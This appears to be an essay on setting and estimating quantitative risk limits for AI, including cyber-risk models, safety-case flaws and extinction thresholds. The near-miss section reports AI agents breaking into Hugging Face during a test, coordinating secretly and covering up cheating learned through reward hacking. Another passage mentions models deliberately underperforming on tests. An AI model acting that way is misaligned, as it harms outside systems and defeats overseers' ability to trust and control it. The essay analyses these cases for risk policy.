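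The total can also grow even if nobody removes a safeguard. Suppose the yearly probability of some attack is 1% without AI, and companies release 20 models in succession, each adding as much risk as its rule allows.

| Rule | Baseline | Yearly probability after 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may raise the risk by 5% of the baseline | Includes all earlier releases | 2.65% |
| Each release may add 0.01 percentage points | Includes all earlier releases | 1.2% |
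| All AI systems together may add 0.01 percentage points | The world without AI | 1.01% |

Setting limits in absolute terms slows the growth in total risk but does not stop it. Only the last rule caps the total, because it counts all AI systems together and uses a fixed baseline. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend an absolute limit measured against a world without AI. That keeps the baseline fixed, but someone would still have to add up the risks from different companies.

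Anthropic recognised part of this in its May 2025 policy. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor, it would acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to reduce that risk through regulation. This would warn the public but would not by itself make anyone safer. A stronger rule would require each company to report both the risk its own model adds and the total risk that all AI systems add, compared with a world without them. A regulator could use the first figure to compare companies and the second to decide when all of them must tighten their safeguards at the same time, which would end the stalemate between the two companies in the example.

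A fixed baseline has a problem too, because the risk without AI becomes harder to estimate every year. By 2035, nobody will have recent data on how often people attempt biological attacks without access to a capable model. A regulator could start from the best estimate for a year before such models were widespread, and revise it only for changes that have little to do with AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better vaccines. This would require some guesswork, but a company could no longer raise the baseline by releasing another model.

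## Can AI risks be estimated well enough to apply such a limit?

Analysts can roughly estimate the yearly cost of a common crime such as AI-assisted ransomware. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have no past cases to check an estimate against, which makes strict limits hard to apply. A limit line of F = 0.01 / N allows an event with a million deaths no more than once in 100 million years. Nobody has shown that they can distinguish that frequency from one a hundred times higher.

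### How a risk model works

A risk model connects what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the work into scenario building, which maps the causes leading from a danger to a harm, and quantification, which attaches numbers to them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. That study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as core damage, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a power cut, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works.

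*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. In the model it explains most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

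The researchers first estimated the baseline risk, without AI. They started with about 700 criminals and gangs who use rented ransomware and assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size and skill. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of these both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

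Data on failed attacks is scarce, so the researchers compared three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts in a year. They got 150 from the hours a group has available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need to succeed to stay motivated. They chose 200. An attack succeeds only if the group completes every step.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
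|---|---|
| Break in | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find important data and systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect files | 90% |
| Keep control of the infected machines | 90% |
| Send the stolen data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps worked, so the probability of a successful attack is the product of all nine, or 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly damage is

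10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The researchers checked this against other data. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as members of these groups do in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million reported worldwide for 2024. The number of attacks fits less well. Records suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but the model includes only 13 per group. The same evidence could therefore support an estimate nearly three times as high.

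To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers could use a model that solved particular tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. This scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

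To combine the answers, a computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values. It repeated this 100,000 times. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
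| A system that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row's most likely value, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of larger losses. The human experts expected much bigger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

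The ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. The $1.7 billion figure therefore doesn't mean that attacks have a 5% chance of costing that much next year. A regulator could compare the results with a cap on expected losses, but not with an F-N line, because the model gives no probability for a single enormous attack. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such attacks separately, since experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

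The models also make simplifications that could greatly change their estimates. They assume that defenders don't respond and that every attacker has full use of the AI, which probably inflates the estimates. They also omit entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimates. The model treats the number of attackers and the size of the ransom as unrelated, although more criminals would take up a crime that became very profitable.

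*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) presents a method meant to find dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss. Traditional methods assume that engineers can identify most failures in advance. That assumption suits a nuclear reactor better than a language model, which people use for almost anything and which may fail in ways that hide the error. An assessor using the method examines four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect.

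For each aspect of the system, the assessor considers harms from both competence and incompetence. For example, a model might help a poisoner because it is good at chemistry, or give a factory dangerous instructions because it is bad at chemistry. The assessor then traces each danger forward to its possible harms, and traces those harms back to the features of the system that could cause them. The assessor uses standard descriptions to place each risk in a band, and records the assumptions in a workbook. The result is a report card covering the aspects of the system.

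This search is more thorough than choosing nine scenarios, but its results are harder to compare with a limit. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, doesn't show whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The two methods would work well together, with the broad search used to choose which scenarios to model numerically.

### What a clean record can prove

If a developer's systems have run for n system-years without causing a catastrophe, that record puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the yearly probability p that a system causes one. The chance of no catastrophe in n system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05.

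To show that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer would therefore need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With thirty systems, that would take 1,000 years, or 10 million years for a limit of 1 in 100 million. If one catastrophe happened in the 30,000 system-years, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 6,300 a year, and the developer would need about 47,000 system-years in total to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit.

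AI companies also replace their models long before such a record could accumulate, and we may learn little about a new model from ten years with an old one. Counting every copy of a model as a separate system doesn't solve the problem, because a million copies that share a flaw may all work well until the same situation triggers it in all of them.

Developers can run simulated tasks much faster than they can accumulate years of real use. Suppose a system completes 30,000 simulated tasks without a dangerous action. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 per task. If customers give it a million similar tasks a year, that still allows up to 100 dangerous actions a year. The estimate also applies to real use only if the test resembles it and the system doesn't behave better because it can tell it is being tested.

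A short clean record doesn't show that the risk is high either. After 100 system-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3% a year, but the true probability could be one in a billion. To show that it is that low, a developer needs an argument about how the system works.

### Errors in the argument itself

Developers can present a safety case, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In one type of safety case about cyberattack risk, developers try to show that a model cannot help particular attackers against particular targets.

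But the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include this possibility:

total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose an argument gives a yearly probability of catastrophe of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability would be 1 in 10,000. The chance of a flaw adds 1 in 10 million (1/1,000 × 1/10,000), which brings the total to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. If the limit is 1 in 100 million, the system passes on the original figure but fails once the chance of a flaw is included.

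Refining the argument until it gives 1 in a trillion would barely change the total risk, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A second argument could help much more. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there would be a 1 in a million chance that both were flawed, and the total would fall to about 1.1 in a billion. But two safety arguments that rely on the same test results are not independent.

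For AI, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems optimistic. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out that tests show only the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test. They add that people tend to get round a model's safeguards within days or even minutes of its release. Any of these could undermine an argument that a model is too weak or too well protected to cause a disaster.

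The chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are both guesses, so this calculation can't give a precise answer, but it can show how confident a developer would have to be in its safety argument. To meet the example's limit of 1 in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 11,000. A regulator can ask what justifies that much confidence in a new kind of safety argument.

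### The mean and the median can give opposite verdicts

An analyst who is unsure about a risk will have a range of estimates, and someone has to decide which one to compare with the limit. Suppose the analyst's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a median of 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that the analyst sees a 5% chance that the true frequency is above 1 in 1,000 a year.

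On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation σ is ln(100) / 1.645, or about 2.8. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so the mean here is about 50 times the median. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, whether the estimated risk falls below it depends on whether the regulator uses the median or the mean.

| Figure | Yearly frequency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Passes by a factor of 10 |
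| Mean | About 5 in 10,000 | Fails by a factor of 5 |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 1,000 | Fails by a factor of 10 |

The mean is usually the right figure to compare with a limit on probability, even though the analyst gives an 80% chance that the risk is below the limit and a developer could truthfully say that it probably is. If there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the median is 1 in a million, but the overall probability of a catastrophe next year is about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that probability comes from the 10% chance of the higher risk. Expected deaths also depend on the mean.

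However, the mean depends heavily on extreme values that nobody can check. In the lognormal example, 88% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the distribution. If the analyst ruled out any frequency above 1 in 100 a year, the mean would fall to about 2 in 10,000, but the median would hardly change.

The cyber models have the same problem. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the mean was higher than the middle half of the results. In two of the nine models, the estimated risk fell when attackers had the AI systems of 2025, partly because the simulated experts thought those systems might mislead skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some high values and lowered the mean.

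A regulator should therefore require the mean, along with the 95th percentile to show how much the mean depends on the extremes. Requiring the mean also gives developers a reason to learn more about their systems. If research in the lognormal example reduced the 95th percentile to 1 in 10,000 but left the median unchanged, the mean would fall to about 2.7 in 100,000 and the system would pass.

### Learning from near misses

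Minor incidents happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide data sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, the agents also communicated secretly through message boards and covered up their cheating.

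The incident is strong evidence against any model in which such a break-in was extremely unlikely, but it is much harder to turn into a rate. The agents were working together, so it makes more sense to count one event than to count each agent separately and conclude that 58% of agents attack outside companies. Estimating a rate from that one event also requires knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble. Companies may also fail to notice some incidents or choose not to disclose them.

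The conditions were unusual too. According to the essay, the agents had learned to cheat because cheating went undetected in training and earned rewards. The test then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in commercial products. Such incidents could be far rarer in ordinary use. But the agents reached a real company's systems, so a limit that covers development as well as release would have to count the attack.

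Extrapolating from such incidents to mass death is unreliable. Suppose analysts recorded ten AI incidents a year that each did harm equivalent to at least one death. With a slope of 1, an event with a million deaths would happen once in 100,000 years, and with a slope of 2, once in 100 billion years. Analysts can't tell from small incidents which slope is right, and the large event may have different causes. An agent that can break into a database may not be able to make a weapon, and a future system might fail in a way that today's systems can't.

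Nuclear regulators can learn more from near misses because they know which safety systems were still available. Since 1979 the NRC has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, in which analysts calculate how likely a problem at a plant was to lead to core damage. For example, a plant might lose its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators. If the other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and operators then have a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time, the near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage.

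If ten such events happened in 1,000 reactor-years, they would imply core damage about once in 100,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating a frequency that low from a clean record would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. Engineers can estimate the frequency from these events only because they know what else would have had to fail, and there is no agreed list of the steps between the Hugging Face attack and a catastrophe.

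Developers can still use AI near misses to correct the estimated probability of individual steps in a risk model. If a developer assumed that agents escape a secure test environment once in 10,000 tests and they escape twice in 500, the developer has to raise that estimate. Near misses can also reveal dangers that nobody had listed. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies separate "known" risks, which someone has formally recorded, from "unknown" ones, and investigate near misses to turn unknown risks into known ones.

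### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They reposted the essay in October 2026, saying that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024.

They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does with accident records. But extinction from AI has no close precedent, and animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are very weak evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is to deduce a probability from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroid impacts because they are purely physical, but no comparable theory explains how AI will develop.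 The third is subjective judgement, which may be no more than a guess.

Their conclusion also depends on the view that when a state restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They think a speculative number can't serve as one. Their example is a ban on the open release of AI models, which would hurt the people and companies who benefit from those models. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that makes forecasts about AI. They also accept that extinction forecasts may help companies with their own decisions.

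The Breakthrough Journal essay is also sceptical. Its writers say they have no special expertise in AI and draw instead on their experience of debates about environmental disaster. The essay calls for examining the path to each catastrophe and the mathematics behind apparently precise claims. It also objects to treating extinction as the standard for safety. It discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. This objection supports a limit that varies with severity, since a fixed target for extinction alone would ignore such a war.

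The forecaster Philip Tetlock argues that even unusual events belong to some wider group. For example, a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations or with countries that left international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual. They seem right that its probability is hard to estimate, because each comparison would give a different answer and no record of past forecasts could show which to trust.

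Risk modellers reply more convincingly that numbers make disagreements easier to locate. If two experts call AI-assisted ransomware "serious", they may not notice that one expects ten criminal groups to use it and the other expects a hundred. Murray and colleagues published detailed figures partly so that critics could identify the ones they reject. The Reactor Safety Study is an encouraging precedent. Critics attacked its probabilities, and the NRC withdrew some of its support in 1979, but the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which were involved in the accident at Three Mile Island later that year.

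*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that the NRC successfully uses expert judgement where data is lacking. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear experts judge equipment that has been in use for decades. Breaking a large question into small ones can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. They may agree about every step listed in a model of a ransomware attack but think the modeller has left out the most important one. A useful check would be to ask the same experts for an overall estimate too, and investigate any large gap between it and the one calculated from the steps.

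Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against bare estimates of extinction risk, but weaker against limits on smaller catastrophes, for which analysts have at least some data about attackers, defences and past attacks. If their argument rules out an estimate of 10%, it also rules out a claim that the risk is below 1 in a million. The disagreement is then about who has to justify their estimate, the government that wants to restrict a system or the company that wants to release it.

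Even very uncertain estimates can show that a system fails a limit. If every credible estimate of a system's annual risk of catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the system fails a limit of 1 in 100 million whichever estimate is right. Showing that a system passes is much harder, because it requires ruling out the high estimates.

### Incentives to report a low number

A company that estimates its own risk has a strong incentive to produce a low figure. Collman and colleagues argue that an honest figure would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether frontier AI companies should be allowed to operate. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect honest figures to be high, because they think building superintelligent AI with today's knowledge would most likely end in disaster. But companies would still have this incentive if the risk were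 lower than Collman and colleagues believe.

A company could lower its risk estimate substantially without inventing any figures. In the ransomware model, the estimated yearly loss depends on nine step probabilities, the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage from each attack. Reducing each of these by a tenth would cut the estimate from $102 million to about $29 million. Each change would be well within the researchers' uncertainty, and a reviewer who looked at them one at a time might accept them all.

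Companies can also lower their estimate of total risk by leaving risks out. Collman and colleagues reviewed five company policies and found that the policies focused on dangers the companies could identify instead of estimating the total. For example, Anthropic promised to show that it had overlooked no substantial danger, but left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish risk estimates for before and after safeguards that include unknown dangers, even if some of the numbers are guesses.

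Outside assessors would help if the developer doesn't choose them. An assessor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has nearly the same incentive as the developer to report a low risk. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the assessors itself. Two teams could also build separate risk models of the same system without seeing each other's results. If one estimated 1 in a million and the other 1 in 1,000, the regulator would know that neither figure was reliable enough to approve the system.

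A safety margin, such as requiring estimates to be ten times below the limit, allows for honest mistakes. It gives little protection against deliberate bias, because a company that knows the margin can lower its estimate by another factor of ten. The regulator should avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. The mean already includes the uncertainty that analysts know about, so the margin should cover what their models leave out, such as a flaw in the argument or a type of attack that nobody considered.

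Publishing the assumptions makes small, convenient changes to them easier to spot. But a company can't publish everything, because a detailed model of a biological attack might help someone carry one out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends tiered disclosure, in which the public might see the model's structure and main results while the regulator and its assessors see the sensitive details.

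A regulator could also make companies forecast events it can soon count, such as how many times in the next six months agents will escape a test environment, or how many users will get round a safeguard in that time. If a company repeatedly underestimates these numbers, the regulator shouldn't give it the benefit of the doubt on its estimates of catastrophic risk. Good forecasts of minor incidents, however, would not prove that a company can estimate the probability of a million deaths.

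## How should benefits and human extinction enter the limit?

An AI system that could kill people might also save lives, for instance by helping researchers discover drugs. A regulator can hold the system to the same limit whatever its benefits, or can weigh the lives it saves against the deaths it may cause. When the possible harm is human extinction, the two approaches lead to very different limits.

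Suppose a system saves a million lives a year, and its only danger is a small chance of killing all eight billion people now alive. If the regulator requires it to save at least as many lives as it costs on average, the yearly probability of extinction p has to satisfy

p × 8 billion ≤ 1 million

so p can be as high as 1.25 in 10,000. If the regulator instead allows 0.1 expected deaths a year regardless of benefits, p can be no higher than 0.1 / 8 billion, or 1.25 in 100 billion.

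The fixed budget is ten million times stricter because it allows a tenth of an expected death a year, while the other rule allows a million. Both rules count every death equally, without any catastrophe aversion, so these allowances account for the whole difference.

The break-even figure is too lenient as a limit. At 1.25 in 10,000 a year, expected deaths equal the lives saved, so the public gains nothing on average and faces a 1.2% chance of extinction over a century. The figure also depends on the alternatives to the system. If a narrower medical program could save 900,000 of those lives with no risk of extinction, the riskier system would save only 100,000 more, and its break-even probability would fall to 1.25 in 100,000.

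The fixed budget can be too strict. It would reject a system with a 1 in a billion yearly chance of causing extinction, which equals eight expected deaths a year, even if that system saved a million lives. ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) rules set a firm upper limit on risk. Below that limit, companies weigh the cost of safety measures, but not the benefits of the activity.

Even some of the people most worried about AI accept that benefits count. Collman and colleagues want developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They note that Anthropic's founders partly justified the company by the safety research it would do, but say they know of no published estimate comparing the risk Anthropic adds with the risk it removes.

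### How much risk is economic growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones treated this as a problem of choosing how long to run a dangerous machine. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People should keep going until

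v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, g / δ is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2%, g / δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so they should never start.

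How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the chance of extinction has reached 4%.

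Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. In a second model, he calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that people should accept in exchange for AI's benefits, so he doesn't have to choose a risk.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
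| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk because of the ceiling on wellbeing. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. In these cases AI cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Across eight billion people, this would prevent 40 million deaths a year, forty times as many as the system in the earlier example.

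A regulator could not simply adopt these percentages as limits, because they are one-time risks and assume benefits that nobody has demonstrated. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. His model also omits the option of waiting until AI is safer. An online extension, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds that option, and a 2025 correction to its code shows that a pause is best in some cases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports Jones's later estimate that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

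### When the worst outcomes dominate

Jones gets finite answers because his model treats extinction as a finite loss, equal to the value of the lives lost. In 2009, the climate economist Martin Weitzman showed that cost-benefit analysis can fail when the possible loss has no upper bound. He assumed that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse (a "fat tail"), and that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Worse outcomes can then add so much to the expected loss that the total is infinite, and a society that took this result literally would give up almost everything it had to reduce the risk slightly.

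The same thing can happen with deaths. Expected deaths along a limit line with a slope of 1 stay finite only because the world's population is finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected to the assumption of unlimited loss. People accept small risks of death for modest rewards when they drive to a restaurant, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck added that once an analyst puts any ceiling on the loss, the expected loss is finite, and a risk with a thin tail can sometimes justify as much spending as one with a fat tail. These objections seem right, but they leave regulators with an answer that depends heavily on where the analyst puts the ceiling and how fast the probabilities fall, and there is little evidence about either.

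### Proposed limits on extinction

Before AI developers, physicists had to consider how much extinction risk is acceptable. Around 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also pointed out that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or an unusual number of stars. One group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

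Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring. The calculation gave only an upper limit, so the true risk could have been zero. Multiplying a probability by the number of people at risk is the ordinary way to calculate expected deaths, though the leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this kind of multiplication "absurd".

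Kent then derived a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste. As he interpreted it, the policy allows a disposal site at most a 1 in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so he concluded that its probability should be far below 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per year. He conceded that this might be too strict for an experiment with large benefits, since basic physics could lead to discoveries that save many lives. Such benefits could justify a risk, but they would not support the physicists' claim that it was negligible.

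Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has proposed a much looser limit. He testified in December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk should be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. He also argued to the journalist Damian Whitworth that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

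The nuclear comparison is weak. The American benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times more lenient than Russell's starting point. The limit for extinction is also surprisingly close to the limit for a meltdown, given that it is supposed to reflect severity. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and the permitted probability fell in proportion to deaths, a limit of 1 in 10 million for the meltdown would imply about 1 in 80 trillion for extinction.

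Russell's comparison with asteroids fits his numbers better. Kent put the risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, the same range as Russell's. But Kent was unconvinced by this "asteroid test", because an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. Governments may also be able to deflect asteroids, so people may not have to accept even the natural risk.

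The following table converts the proposals into expected deaths for today's population.

| Basis for the limit | Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even with a million lives saved | 1.25 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| Russell, more lenient figure | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Russell, stricter figure | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| Budget of 0.1 expected deaths | 1.25 in 100 billion | 0.1 |
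| Kent, present lives only | Well below 1 in a quadrillion | Well below 0.00001 |

Russell's more lenient figure, 1 in 100 million, would look strict if we considered only individual risk. Khlaaf and West quote the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed the same figure as the lower design target for each person's yearly risk from nuclear power. Extinction would kill everyone, so Russell's limit would expose each person to the same risk as living near a power station that met Starr's target.

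Some AI researchers give probabilities far above any of these limits. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That is more than 1% a year, which is about a million times Russell's lenient figure, more than 80 times the break-even probability, and over 3,000 times the yearly probability of failure that American engineers aim for in a typical bridge (about 1 in 320,000).

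Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026 he said developers were off by a factor of 10 million to 50 million, as Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports. The larger figures appear to come from comparing a total probability of 10% to 50% with a one-year limit. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years, the factor would still be about 1 million to 7 million.

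Beth Barnes, who heads METR, drew the line much higher. In a podcast interview quoted in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, she said that a 1% risk of an AI takeover makes the stakes very high even for someone who cares only about people now alive. She expected most of the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth whole percentage points of risk that civilisation is destroyed. A takeover might not kill everyone, but if it did, a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI system that ended death would have to arrive about 16 months sooner to make up for an extra 1% risk of extinction.

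### Counting people who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Kent roughly estimated their number at 10¹⁷, assuming that about ten billion people live at any one time, each for a hundred years, and that humanity survives for the billion years in which Earth may remain habitable. Counting these lives makes extinction about ten million times worse, so Kent's limit becomes stricter by the same factor, well below 1 in 10²² a year.

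Kent thought future people should count equally, and noted that British radiation policy gives them at least as much protection as people alive now. But he conceded that it is unclear who bears the loss if they never exist. He suggested asking whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did and the survivors could rebuild. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on the future.

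Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is more sceptical. He observes that an enormous amount is at stake if the loss includes every life until the sun burns out, but that more mundane harms are far more likely. This is a reason to count other harms as well as extinction, though it doesn't show that future lives have no value.

Counting future generations need not make the limit stricter, because they can benefit from AI too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites an estimate that natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about 1 in a million a year. If an AI system could remove all of this risk, it could itself carry an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year without lowering humanity's chance of survival. This break-even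 point is the same whether a billion or 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, because natural dangers and AI threaten the same future lives.

Jones found that giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable one-time risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI did not affect the death rate. When AI halved the death rate, it rose from 30% to 91%, since longer lives would benefit every later generation. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumed benefits.

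Very large numbers of future lives raise Weitzman's problem again. If a developer claimed a 1 in a trillion chance of securing 10³⁰ future lives, the expected benefit would outweigh the lives of everyone alive today. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. Someone who can save a million lives for certain might be offered a 99% chance of saving ten times as many instead. That seems a good exchange, and so does each further one that multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 1,000 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and the number of lives that might be saved has more than a thousand digits.

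Someone who accepts every exchange gives up the certainty of saving a million lives for a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody. Refusing any exchange means turning down a vastly better outcome to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Someone could also approve each exchange yet prefer saving the original million lives to taking the final gamble, though those preferences would be circular. Beckstead and Thomas concluded that every option has an unattractive consequence.

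A regulator can avoid most of this problem by counting only people now alive, which caps severity at eight billion deaths. But extinction then counts as hardly worse than a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors. As a compromise, the regulator could give the loss of humanity's future a fixed weight. If that weight were equivalent to another 80 billion deaths, for example, the limit on extinction would be 11 times stricter. The choice of weight is a moral judgement, but its effect on the limit is limited and easy to see.

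### Does extinction justify any cost?
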